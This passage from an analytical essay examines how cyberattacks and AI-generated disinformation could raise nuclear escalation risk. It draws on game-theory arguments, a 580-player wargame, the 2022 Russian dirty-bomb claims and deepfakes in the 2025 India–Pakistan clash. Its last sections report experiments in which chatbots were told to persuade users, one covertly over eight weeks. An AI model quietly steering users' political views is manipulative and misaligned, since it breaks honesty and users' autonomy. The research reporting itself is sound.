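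Whether the owner would then doubt its ability to retaliate depends on the country. Acton describes fears of being disarmed as acute in China, Russia, Pakistan and probably North Korea, while the United States currently has little such fear. The fear is easier to understand in a state with a small force and few communication links than in one with a large fleet of submarines.

The argument that cyberattacks encourage pre-emption looks weakest at its last step, from doubt to dangerous action, if leaders act purely on rational calculation. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that a state that discovers holes in its NC3 has learned that it is weaker than it thought, which is a reason to compromise. Lindsay later listed 21 ways in which cyber operations might lead to nuclear escalation and rated only four as plausible. He rated pressure to use weapons before losing them as merely possible, because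 it needs extra assumptions about why leaders would not back down instead.

There is a stronger case that cyber threats make nuclear use more likely by leading governments to loosen control over their weapons, because a government can do this in peacetime without deciding to attack anyone. For example, it might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use, for fear that hackers could use them to block an authorised launch. Acton thinks the fear of hackers could also lead to an especially dangerous kind of delegation, in which a government gives launch authority to the many junior officers who can pass on an order without electronic communications. One of them might mistake a local breakdown for an attack. Each of these precautions reduces the pressure to strike first by making it more certain that weapons can be launched when ordered, but also makes unauthorised or mistaken use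 more likely.

### An advantage that must stay secret

Gartzke and Lindsay are more worried about an intrusion that the victim never notices. They contrast hacking with nuclear weapons, which a state can show off without weakening them much, because an enemy that knows all about a missile still cannot reliably stop it. The Soviet Union was secretive about most military matters, but it paraded missiles through Red Square and let foreign satellites observe its bases. Both superpowers could therefore see roughly how much damage a war would do to them, which gave them a reason to settle disputes.

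A way into the enemy's NC3, by contrast, makes a poor threat because it usually stops working once revealed. A vague warning sounds like a bluff, but adding details would show the victim what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem and conclude that operations against NC3 are "better for winning than warning".

The two sides can therefore enter a crisis with different beliefs about what a war would do to them. Suppose that two states dispute territory worth 100 to each, and each expects to suffer losses of 1,000 in a nuclear war. Any division of the territory is then better for both than war. Then suppose that one state secretly disables the other's NC3 and comes to believe that it would win a war with losses of only 10. War is now worth 90 to it, so it will refuse any offer below 90. The other state still thinks that war would be ruinous for both, so it offers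 half and waits for its rival to back down. It would give up 90 to avoid a nuclear war if it knew that its NC3 was disabled, but its rival cannot prove this without revealing the intrusion.

Gartzke and Lindsay work out what might happen in a crisis, depending on whether hackers have compromised the target's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and what the target has noticed. The target may also "detect" an intrusion that never took place.

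| What the target detects | Its NC3 is sound | Hackers have compromised its NC3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | The two sides misjudge each other and may go to war |
| An intrusion that it cannot fix | The rival may bluff it into concessions, or it may feel pressure to use its weapons | The rival may briefly coerce it, or it may feel pressure to use its weapons |
| An intrusion that it can fix | Mistrust grows and the crisis may worsen | Mistrust grows and the crisis may worsen |

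They expect the danger to be greatest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. The stronger state is good at breaking into computer systems, and the weaker one is less likely to notice. A small arsenal also makes destroying every weapon before launch look more feasible. Yet the weaker state may go to the brink of war because it thinks its deterrent works.

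The argument holds only if an attacker trusts an untested hack enough to risk nuclear war and is ready to follow it with a strike. Canopy Wing, a US Cold War programme for disrupting Soviet command, reportedly included computer-simulated voices that would give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay doubt that anyone would have carried out such a plan without a strike, because the Soviets would have restored their communications and assumed that an attack was coming. The United States would have had one chance to use the plan, and would have needed to destroy the Soviet forces while their communications were disrupted.

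Secrecy is also a matter of degree. Some malicious hardware might take so long to remove that an attacker could reveal it and still use it as a threat for a while. During the Cold War, the United States let the Soviet Union know that it could find and sink Soviet missile submarines, without giving away the most sensitive details. Gartzke and Lindsay themselves think that hacking NC3 adds only slightly to a very small risk. Lindsay nevertheless rates the secrecy problem as the most dangerous item on his list, because it could lead even clear-thinking leaders into war, while most of the others depend on confusion or error.

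The secrecy problem and the argument from fear make opposite assumptions about what the victim knows, so the same intrusion cannot create both dangers at once, but it could create one after the other. A government might take a hard line because it trusts its deterrent, and then discover during the crisis that the deterrent may not work.

### Spying that looks like preparation for attack

A victim may also discover an intruder who meant no harm. Lindsay describes how Ben Buchanan, in the book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, applied the political scientist Robert Jervis's security dilemma to hacking. In this dilemma, the steps that one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, or at least make it feel less safe. With NC3, the protective step is espionage, because a government that looks inside a rival's command system might see preparations for a launch in time to respond. But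 spies and saboteurs break in the same way, so an owner who finds a spy's program cannot quickly tell what it is for.

Spy satellites can also gather information for an attack, but Acton sees an important difference in what the target learns. A state that hides its missiles from satellites usually never finds out whether the camouflage worked, whereas a state that discovers an intruder in its NC3 knows that at least some of its defences have failed. Even if its analysts prove that the program can only copy files, another program could get in the same way and do damage. The stolen files could also be dangerous if they show where mobile missiles are hidden. A government might therefore have reason to worry even if it correctly identified the intrusion as espionage.

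A state's response to finding malware in its nuclear systems depends heavily on timing. In peacetime, it can spend months studying the malware and fixing the vulnerability, although the discovery may make it less trusting in the next crisis. During a crisis, its leaders may have to decide how to respond before the analysts have finished. Acton also expects the reaction to vary by country. China or Russia might see American spying as an attempt to gain the ability to block their missiles. The United States is more confident that its forces would survive, but might see Chinese or Russian spying as a prelude to nuclear use.

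One reason for doubt is that rivals constantly spy on each other and know it. If a government already assumes that foreign spies are trying to enter its NC3, finding an intrusion should not make an attack seem much more likely. A discovery is most dangerous when leaders thought their systems were closed to outsiders, or when it coincides with other signs of attack. Lindsay rates this kind of escalation as possible rather than plausible, because the government that finds the intrusion must also assume the worst and see some advantage in acting on it.

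### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

Entanglement, which can make a conventional operation look like the start of a nuclear attack, is common. Acton notes that every nuclear-armed state except the United Kingdom has aircraft, missiles or other delivery systems that can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. In the Carnegie Endowment's volume on entanglement, Russian contributors write that their country bases nuclear and conventional forces together for economic and administrative reasons, not to deter attacks on the conventional ones.

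Shared command systems are also attractive targets. Peczeli and Bahney (2021) find that American, Russian and Chinese military doctrines all call for attacks on command systems in a conventional war, and that the targets could include systems essential to nuclear operations. According to the Nautilus Institute's *For Better or for Worse the Future of C3I Entanglement*, the risk is likely to grow as states rely more on shared systems and as cyber and other non-nuclear weapons get better at disabling them. Hacking carries the added danger that malicious code can spread. An attacker trying to avoid nuclear systems might still infect one through a connection it did not know about.

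An attack on American early-warning satellites could be misunderstood. The satellites watch for nuclear missiles heading for the United States, but they also detect non-nuclear missiles, which helps regional defences prepare. In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton imagines Russia attacking these satellites during a war so that its non-nuclear missiles can get past defences in Europe.

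Suppose Russian hackers get into a ground station and corrupt the data from one US early-warning satellite. Russian leaders see this as a mild step, since it kills nobody and engineers can undo it. But US officers lose part of their view of Russian missile launches. Because the satellite also supports the defence of the United States itself, they may conclude that Russia wants to weaken that defence before firing a few nuclear missiles. The National Interest's *How Russia, China or America Could Accidentally Start a Nuclear War* quotes Acton describing a similar American reaction to an attack on warning systems. The United States could react this way even if it had no fear of losing its second-strike capability, so the mechanism could work even against a state with very secure forces.

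A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on Washington's reasoning. Before the hack, it puts the chance that Russia is preparing a nuclear strike at 2 per cent. It thinks that Russia would hack the satellite 90 per cent of the time if it were preparing such a strike, and 30 per cent of the time if it were only fighting a conventional war. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives a new estimate of

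(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.3) ≈ 0.06, or 6 per cent.

If the satellite had no conventional use, Russia would have little reason to hack it in a purely conventional war. If the chance of such a hack were 1 per cent instead of 30, the new estimate would be about 65 per cent.

Entanglement therefore makes an attack on the satellite more likely, but it also makes the attack weaker evidence of a nuclear plan. The misunderstanding that Acton fears is most likely if officials overlook the conventional motive for the attack, as officers might if they have trained for years to think of the satellite as part of nuclear warning.

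Even an estimate of 65 per cent is below the pre-emption threshold of 80 per cent in the earlier example, though the loss of warning might also lower that threshold. A less drastic response is more likely, such as a nuclear threat or a higher level of alert. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on NC3. If the United States raised its alert level, Russia would see American nuclear forces preparing for action after what it had considered a minor operation, and would have to guess why.

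### A wargame with 580 players

All these arguments depend on how leaders would behave. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) tested some of the assumptions in a wargame that 580 people played between 2018 and 2020. The players formed 115 teams, usually of four to six people, at universities, military colleges, a nuclear weapons laboratory and online. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear-armed state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

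The game had two scenarios. In the first, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region, takes control of the region and threatens to defend it with nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first. Some groups played only the first scenario.

The researchers randomly gave each team a cyber exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. The exploit could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and a vulnerability meant that the neighbour had such an exploit against the team. The briefing slides described the two in almost the same words, with a high probability of success and an effect of unknown duration.

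Each team wrote a plan and chose from 16 possible actions, including a nuclear alert, a cyberattack on the neighbour's NC3 and a nuclear attack. The players then answered questions individually about their reasons. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The main results were:

| What the team had | Put forces on nuclear alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
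| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% of 30 teams | 11% of 26 teams |
| Exploit only | 41% of 27 teams | 21% of 24 teams |
| Vulnerability only | 28% of 30 teams | None of 23 teams |
| Neither | 28% of 28 teams | None of 24 teams |

None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of hackers led to pre-emption. In the second scenario they were also the least likely to go on alert. About 60 per cent of their players said after the first scenario that the vulnerability had made them more cautious about nuclear use, and 48 per cent said so after the second. Some explained that they doubted their weapons would work. This fits the earlier point that the threshold for pre-emption need not fall if damage to NC3 hampers a first strike as much as a second.

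The exploit had a stronger effect. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of the teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92 per cent of the teams with both. Many used it in plans to destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for that scenario described such an attack, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3, and 19 of those combined it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. One team planned to hack the NC3, destroy the nuclear weapons with conventional attacks, retake the lost territory and force the neighbour to surrender.

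Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. Some of that confidence came from the game's briefing, which gave the exploit a high probability of success. But players took the same words less seriously when they described a threat. Many vulnerable teams planned to repair their systems, although they had been briefed that it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit also included one in their plans for the second scenario, which probably reflects some misplaced faith in hacking.

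The percentages imply that only about eight teams used nuclear weapons, five with only an exploit and three with both an exploit and a vulnerability. If the exploit made no difference, the chance that all eight would be among the 50 teams that had one would be less than 1 per cent, so the exploit probably did matter. The gap between 21 per cent for teams with only an exploit and 11 per cent for teams with both could easily be luck. The absence of nuclear use among the 23 teams with only a vulnerability is weak reassurance, because it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 12 per cent, which would be alarming in a real crisis.

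Some vulnerable teams also delegated the authority to launch or planned to automate it, hoping to preserve their ability to retaliate and to deter the neighbour. One team with both an exploit and a vulnerability told lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3, so a hack alone could have started a nuclear war. The list of 16 actions did not include delegation or automation, so there is no count of how many teams would have chosen them. Still, some teams thought of them unprompted, which supports Acton's concern about looser control.

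The game had no live opponent and allowed only one move per scenario, so it could not show whether a neighbour unaware of the exploit would stand firm, as Gartzke and Lindsay expect. Vulnerable teams knew that an attack was possible, but none watched their links fail while missiles might be on the way, which is the situation where the fear argument is strongest. The researchers also made the exploit much more powerful than any they thought likely against an NC3 system with good backups. All the players knew that nobody would die, and only 16 per cent reported nuclear expertise.

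### Whether past restraint applies to NC3

Real cyber operations have led to much less escalation than theories might suggest. Schneider summarises research on large collections of incidents, cyber operations in conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments. The research found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. In some cases the operations seem to have made crises more stable, perhaps because they gave leaders an alternative to military force.

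NC3 has no comparable record, because no cyberattack on a nuclear-armed state's command system during a crisis is publicly known. Whether the calm would extend to NC3 depends on its causes. One common explanation is that cyber operations do little physical damage and their effects soon pass. This is less reassuring for NC3, since losing a warning system for even half an hour could matter enormously if the enemy might strike in that time. Another explanation is that civilian and military users share so many networks that attackers hold back for fear of wider damage. That fear may protect commercial systems, but it should do less to deter an attack on a specialised nuclear network.

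The difficulty of building and maintaining an exploit applies better to NC3. It should make attacks on NC3 rare, but it does not show what would happen after one. Schneider also suggests that cyberattacks provoke less emotion than open uses of force. This may not hold for attacks on NC3, because past victims did not fear that they were about to lose their nuclear deterrent.

The record of past cyber operations is also a biased sample, because governments presumably avoid many operations that they think could start a war. Even many operations that seemed safe to the people who ordered them are poor evidence about what would happen after one that seemed reckless.

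*The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) suggests why the pattern might reverse in a severe crisis. When war seems unlikely, states can treat a cyber operation as a way to release pressure, because it is covert, temporary and kills nobody. Once war seems likely, however, they have an incentive to use their cyber weapons early, since these work best as a surprise. The American attack on Iran in February 2026 is consistent with this argument, as Cyber Command was among the first to act. But the United States had already decided to strike, so the attack does not show that hacking caused the war.

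The wargame results also support this. Of the teams that had only an exploit, 45 per cent used it in the first scenario and 82 per cent in the second. Teams that also had a vulnerability were about half as likely to use the exploit in the first scenario, but 92 per cent used it in the second. Teams therefore became more willing to hack NC3 as the crisis worsened, and fear of a similar attack in return did little to restrain them.

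Restraint about nuclear weapons held up much better. Most teams refused to use them even after an invasion, and players often wrote that they would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war. This restraint is a better reason to expect caution from the victim of an attack on NC3 than the mild reactions to past cyber operations are. It gives less reason to expect caution from an attacker that believes it has disabled the enemy's ability to retaliate.

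## Influence on what decision-makers believe

Unlike the teams in Schneider's wargame, who could trust their briefing slides, leaders in a real crisis cannot be sure their information is reliable. An adversary that cannot get into their command systems may still use digital means to change what they believe about its intentions (cyber-cognitive influence).

### What the term covers

"Cyber-cognitive influence" is not a settled term, and it overlaps with several better-known ones. The closest is probably "computerised political-cognitive influence", which Bronk suggests in *New Problems in Hybrid Warfare* as a replacement for "cognitive warfare". Bronk quotes one definition of cognitive warfare as the use of cyber tools to alter how an enemy thinks and to hinder its decisions. Another definition confines the term to attempts to reshape a country's domestic politics. Either would include a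 years-long campaign to divide a population. Cyber-cognitive influence is narrower because it concerns the beliefs of decision-makers.

Propaganda, such as leaflets dropped on enemy troops, is aimed at large audiences and needs no digital technology. A forged message to one general is therefore not propaganda. A cyber-enabled information operation uses hacking or computer networks to obtain or spread material, and its audience can be anyone. Many such operations also count as cyber-cognitive influence, which requires that they change what decision-makers believe.

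Ordinary diplomatic signalling is harder to exclude. A president who posts a threat to a rival online is using digital means to change a decision-maker's beliefs, so the definition, read literally, includes the post. But a government sends a diplomatic signal openly and wants the recipient to treat it as the government's word, even if it is a bluff. Hersman, Brewer and colleagues, in *Influence and Escalation*, describe influence operations as using information in "covert, deniable, or obscure ways". It makes sense to add a similar condition here, so that a message counts only if the sender hides who wrote it, how it was made or what it leaves out.

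A message can influence decision-makers without being false. In *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Herbert Lin includes true but misleading material, provocative content and distractions among the things that corrupt the information people rely on.

A forged radar track counts as both a cyberattack and influence on decision-makers only if an officer sees it and believes it. If a machine responds to it automatically, it is only a classical cyberattack. Something similar happened in 2013, when hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices briefly fell by $136 billion, which Bronk links to trading algorithms that followed social media. To the extent that programs did the selling, the false message lowered prices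 without changing anyone's mind.

A genuine document can also mislead if related information is withheld. Suppose hackers steal a government's plan for a nuclear first strike and publish it during a crisis, but leave out the memo in which the president rejected it. The omission makes this cyber-cognitive influence, even though everything published is true. Russian intelligence used a similar method in 2016, when it released the Clinton campaign's stolen emails through a false persona called Guccifer 2.0, although its audience was mainly American voters. True information can matter a great deal in nuclear politics. According to *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* (Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, 2020), Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly because of intelligence reports that the Kennedy administration had considered a pre-emptive strike plan the year before.

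The hardest case is a deepfake (an AI-made recording or image that passes for real) that fools the public but not the leader. The leader may know within minutes that the video is fake and still face crowds demanding revenge. The definition covers this case because the leader now expects restraint to have worse consequences.

In the earlier formula, public anger adds to the loss from waiting, whether or not the enemy attacks. With a loss of 80 from striking first and 100 from being struck first, an added loss of 5 would lower the pre-emption threshold from 0.80 to 0.75. Few leaders would give public anger even that much weight against nuclear war. It is more likely to push them into a conventional strike or a higher alert level.

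### Four ways to reach a leader

False or misleading information can reach a leader through intelligence reports, advisers, public pressure or messages from a rival. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr compare today's conditions with those of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which helps show how each route has changed.

In 1962 the United States relied on U-2 aircraft to photograph the Soviet missile sites in Cuba. Satellites would now probably reveal a similar deployment earlier. But Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr warn that having plenty of information is not the same as interpreting it correctly, since a photograph of a missile does not show how its owner intends to use it. Much of the new information is also unverified, which gives forgers more places to plant false information.

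An adversary can also gain a lot by making one lie look like several separate observations, because the planted reports seem to confirm each other. Suppose analysts put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent and then receive three reports, each three times as likely to appear if an attack is coming as if it is not. If the reports are independent, the estimate should rise to about 36 per cent. If they all come from one person, they should count as one report at most, and the estimate should rise to no more than about 6 per cent.

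An adversary could also influence a leader through advisers. Kennedy and Khrushchev both reacted aggressively at first and later came to prefer caution, but each had to resist more hawkish advisers or partners. An adversary that cannot deceive the president might deceive one of these people, or supply material that helps one side of the argument. The president would then hear the false report from a trusted colleague, possibly without learning its source. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr add that security policy has become more partisan, which makes it harder for officials to agree on what a rival wants.

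The public route to influencing leaders has probably changed most. In 1962 the White House persuaded *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to delay their reports until Kennedy had addressed the nation. That gave him time to deliberate in private, which a president would be unlikely to get today. Leaders now often face demands to respond before anyone has checked what happened.

Rivals can also send messages directly. During the Cuban missile crisis, it could take the US Navy many hours to decipher a top-secret message. By 2017, President Trump could address Kim Jong Un on Twitter in seconds, without any expert seeing the message first. Fast communication can help leaders reassure each other, but it gives them less time to notice an ambiguous phrase or an impostor. In 2022, forgers made a deepfake of President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender.

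Recipients can misunderstand a direct message even when it is genuine. In 1962 American ships dropped depth charges to signal to Soviet submarines that they should surface. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear weapons, and the crew of one submarine thought they might be under attack. According to Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, only one officer's persistent opposition prevented a nuclear response.

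A third party may deceive one rival about the other's intentions and so provoke a war between them, which strategists call a "catalytic" war. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) gives the example of a false-flag operation in which a third party attacks a state's NC3 while posing as someone else, and the victim thinks that its main rival is preparing to strike. The Modern War Institute at West Point lists false information, the complexity of information and greater automation in NC3 among the features of the digital age that make this kind of crisis harder to manage.

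### How people judge under pressure

Johnson treats escalation as mainly a matter of perception. How leaders interpret a rival state's actions depends on what they already believe and how much time they have to think.

Traditional theories of deterrence allowed for some irrationality but assumed that it was small and random. Trinkunas and Lin summarise later psychological research that found large and systematic departures from rational choice, particularly when people face surprise or time pressure. Under these conditions, people tend to use mental shortcuts instead of careful analysis. Rose McDermott, who contributed to the same collection, argues that high stakes also encourage these shortcuts and that new technology will probably make the problem worse.

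People often judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. A vivid video of a burning airfield may therefore sway a leader more than a written report that the airfield is intact. Careful checking would correct the mistake, but a leader who thinks missiles will land in ten minutes may not wait for it. This is one reason a forger would prefer to release a fake late in a crisis, when leaders have the least time to check it.

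Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and accept evidence that fits what one already believes. A leader who considers a rival aggressive may accept a doubtful recording of its generals planning an attack, but demand much stronger evidence before believing their denial. Leaders are therefore easiest to deceive with lies that match what they already suspect. The same bias can also make a leader underestimate a threat. If an adversary's troops have held exercises near the border every spring, a few false reports of another exercise might be enough to hide preparations for a real attack.

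Overconfidence makes leaders overrate their own forces or their ability to predict events. Trinkunas and Lin suggest that it affected Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022, when Russian leaders apparently expected a quick victory. An influence campaign could encourage overconfidence by exaggerating the enemy's weakness. Overconfident leaders may also be too sure that they can recognise a fake.

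These tendencies do not make a disastrous decision likely in any particular crisis. Most of the players in Schneider's wargame were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Kennedy and Khrushchev became more careful as the Cuban Missile Crisis went on, which fits the idea that time improves judgement, though one crisis cannot prove it.

### Lin's three scenarios

In the Bulletin article, Lin is concerned that AI has made misleading content much easier to produce. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write enormous amounts of new text, and AI can increasingly make images and video as well. These tools require little expertise, so many more people can use them to interfere in a crisis.

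Lin describes three hypothetical crises: one over Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that triggers a crisis in Europe (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). Drollette (2026), in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat*, explains that AI-made content could shape perceptions, contaminate intelligence and disrupt the signals nuclear states use to show each other their intentions.

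In the NATO exercise, a forger might need to invent little, because real troops and aircraft would already be moving and only their purpose would be in doubt. A forged order or recording of a commander could make the exercise look like cover for an attack. Forged signals could do similar damage in Korea, where the two governments have few trusted ways to check each other's intentions.

In an extract reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin also worries about analysts facing a flood of plausible false leads, each of which they must treat as potentially meaningful. If analysts can check 50 reports a day and receive exactly 50, five of which matter, they will find all five. If an adversary adds 500 fakes and the analysts cannot tell which reports to check first, they will find, on average, fewer than one of the five. Real analysts would do better because they know which sources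 to trust, but every fake that looks worth checking still takes time. The flood could also hide a real attack, so it will not always make leaders more fearful.

The scenarios show ways AI-made content could contribute to nuclear use but cannot show how often it would. Lin goes further in the extract, writing that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does. Two recent crises involving false or unsupported nuclear claims offer little support for this.

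### The "dirty bomb" claims of October 2022

In the autumn of 2022, Ukrainian offensives were pushing back the Russian forces that had invaded in February. About 25,000 Russian troops risked being trapped on the west bank of the Dnipro, near Kherson. Western leaders were already worried about Russian nuclear threats and about intercepted conversations in which members of the Russian military discussed using nuclear weapons. Russian officials then began to claim that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb (a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material) and blame Russia.

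The idea had circulated before. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Russian Misinformation About Ukrainian Radiological Weapons Capabilities and Intentions* describes a Russian newspaper article from 15 February, shortly before the invasion, that cited a Ukrainian request to NATO for protective clothing as evidence that Ukraine was planning a man-made disaster. But in October, senior officials took up the story together. CSIS's *Six Days in October* gives a chronology.

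On Sunday 23 October, the state news agency RIA Novosti published the claim on its website, citing unnamed sources in several countries. In *Russia's disinformation dirty bomb and spy dramas in the Arctic*, Antelava describes what followed as highly coordinated. A post on the agency's Telegram channel received more than 1.1 million views, according to EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation. The same day, Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu telephoned his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts to warn them. The United States, Britain and France quickly issued a joint statement calling the allegation "transparently false" and warning Russia not to use it as a pretext for escalation.

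On 24 October 2022, the chief of Russia's general staff, Valery Gerasimov, called his American and British counterparts. Lieutenant General Igor Kirillov, who led Russia's radiological defence forces, said that two Ukrainian organisations had instructions to build a dirty bomb and that the work was in its "final stage", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Claims Ukraine in 'Final Stage' of Creating 'Dirty Bomb'* (2022). He also said Russian troops were preparing to operate in a radioactive environment. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that Russia might be planning a false-flag attack.

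On 25 October, Russian officials complained that the West was not taking the warning seriously. President Biden said that using a tactical nuclear weapon would be an "incredibly serious mistake". When asked whether Russia was preparing a false-flag operation, he said he did not know.

President Putin repeated the claim on 26 October, at a meeting of security chiefs from former Soviet states. Earlier that day he had overseen Russia's annual nuclear exercise, which simulated a massive strike and included launches of a land-based and a submarine-based missile. Shoigu called the Indian and Chinese defence ministers. India's minister, Rajnath Singh, told him that neither side should use nuclear or radiological weapons.

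On 27 October, Putin again accused Ukraine of planning to use a dirty bomb, but said Russia had no political or military reason to use nuclear weapons there. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, threatened a "very significant response" to any nuclear use. On 28 October, a Russian diplomat at the United Nations said Ukraine wanted to use the dirty bomb to draw the West into the war. The warnings of an imminent attack then stopped abruptly. Russia completed its withdrawal from Kherson on 9 November.

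CSIS considers five explanations, several of which could be true at once:

| Why Russia made the claims | How CSIS weighs the explanation |
|---|---|
| To prepare a pretext for using nuclear weapons | Fits much of the evidence, including the diplomatic calls and the announced preparations for a radioactive battlefield |
| To threaten Ukraine and its supporters | Weaker, because Russia made no clear demands and US officials saw no unusual movements of its nuclear forces |
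| Because Russian leaders sincerely believed the story | Fits much of the same evidence as the pretext explanation |
| To frighten Russians into supporting the war | Hard to assess, but Putin has invented foreign threats before |
| To distract from other activity | Hard to assess from public sources |

CSIS leaves the motive open, but Polina Sinovets is much more certain. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Drollette summarises, she argues that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. She thinks he aimed to intimidate Ukraine and its allies so that they would not destroy the Russian forces withdrawing across the Dnipro. The Bulletin notes that there was no evidence of a Ukrainian dirty bomb, and quotes her view that the world came very close to a second Cuban Missile Crisis.

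The military situation supports Sinovets's reading, since Russia needed time to withdraw its troops. But the warnings ended 12 days before the withdrawal did, when the threat would still have been useful. Russia may have stopped because China and India objected, or because it thought its message had been understood. The withdrawal may also not have been the reason for the warnings. The lack of evidence for a bomb shows that the claim was unfounded, but Russian leaders could still have believed it, especially if their intelligence services told them what they expected to hear.

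Only part of this episode counts as cyber-cognitive influence. Shoigu's phone calls were diplomacy, whether or not he was lying, because he spoke openly for his government. The online story, which cited unnamed sources, fits the definition better, but Western leaders would have heard the claim without it.

The campaign's attempt to make Western governments fear a Ukrainian bomb failed within hours. But the campaign made them more worried about what Russia might do, because they wondered why it would tell such a story. Leaders can reject a message completely and still change their estimate of the sender's intentions. The United States responded almost entirely with public statements and private diplomacy. It did not make a show of nuclear force, which Russian leaders might have taken as confirmation of their fears if they believed their own story.

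### False content in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025

The short conflict between nuclear-armed India and Pakistan in May 2025 featured a wave of AI-generated content, according to the Global Challenges Foundation (2025). Modern Diplomacy's *How AI-Powered Disinformation Could Ignite a Nuclear Crisis in South Asia* describes the hours after India struck Pakistan's Nur Khan airbase on 10 May. Social media users shared AI-made satellite images, fake videos of damaged airfields and an audio recording in which a senior Pakistani commander appeared to declare a nuclear alert. A deepfake of Pakistan's prime minister seeming to concede defeat spread widely before anyone debunked it. Indian television channels broadcast old or AI-generated footage as if it came from the battlefield.

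The fake alert is particularly worrying because it imitated a signal that Indian leaders would have watched for. Pakistan's doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons early in response to a conventional attack, so an alert would have been believable. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* also mentions the recording, but its account is so similar to Modern Diplomacy's that it may not be independent confirmation.

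Much less is known about the effect on leaders. Modern Diplomacy's opinion piece reports panic in the region but does not name any official who believed the recording or changed a decision because of it. Both governments had their own intelligence on Pakistan's nuclear forces and could communicate through a military hotline. They agreed to a ceasefire the same day, so the false content evidently did not prevent one. It may still have affected them in ways neither would disclose, for example by making officials spend time checking the recording or by increasing public pressure for another strike.

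### Experiments on AI persuasion

The cases reveal so little about what leaders believed that experiments on persuasion are worth considering, though these mostly involve ordinary people and domestic politics. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the models to change people's minds. Participants rated their agreement with political statements before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with a control group.

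Models persuaded people more when told to provide information than when told to use other techniques. Providing information moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when models were simply told to be as persuasive as they could. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect on their opinions remained.

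A change of opinion may not lead to action, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 2026) tested whether conversations with AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, the conversations substantially increased the number who signed. The approaches that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the added signatures came mainly from people who already did.

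Participants in these studies were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people do for long in ordinary life. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions. For the next eight weeks, one version quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

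| Experiment | What the AI did | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | One persuasive conversation | Opinions moved by about 9 to 12 points out of 100 with the leading models |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | One conversation about a petition | The share who signed rose by 12.8 points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | Support moved by 1 percentage point, which could be chance |
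| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | Support moved by 21 percentage points |

On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, hidden persuasion had an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation. One reason was that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the users it was meant to persuade never saw a mention. But even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

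The contrast arises because it is hard to get the target to have the conversation, not because AI is weak at persuasion. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an advantage over skilled people.

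### Whether the results apply to leaders

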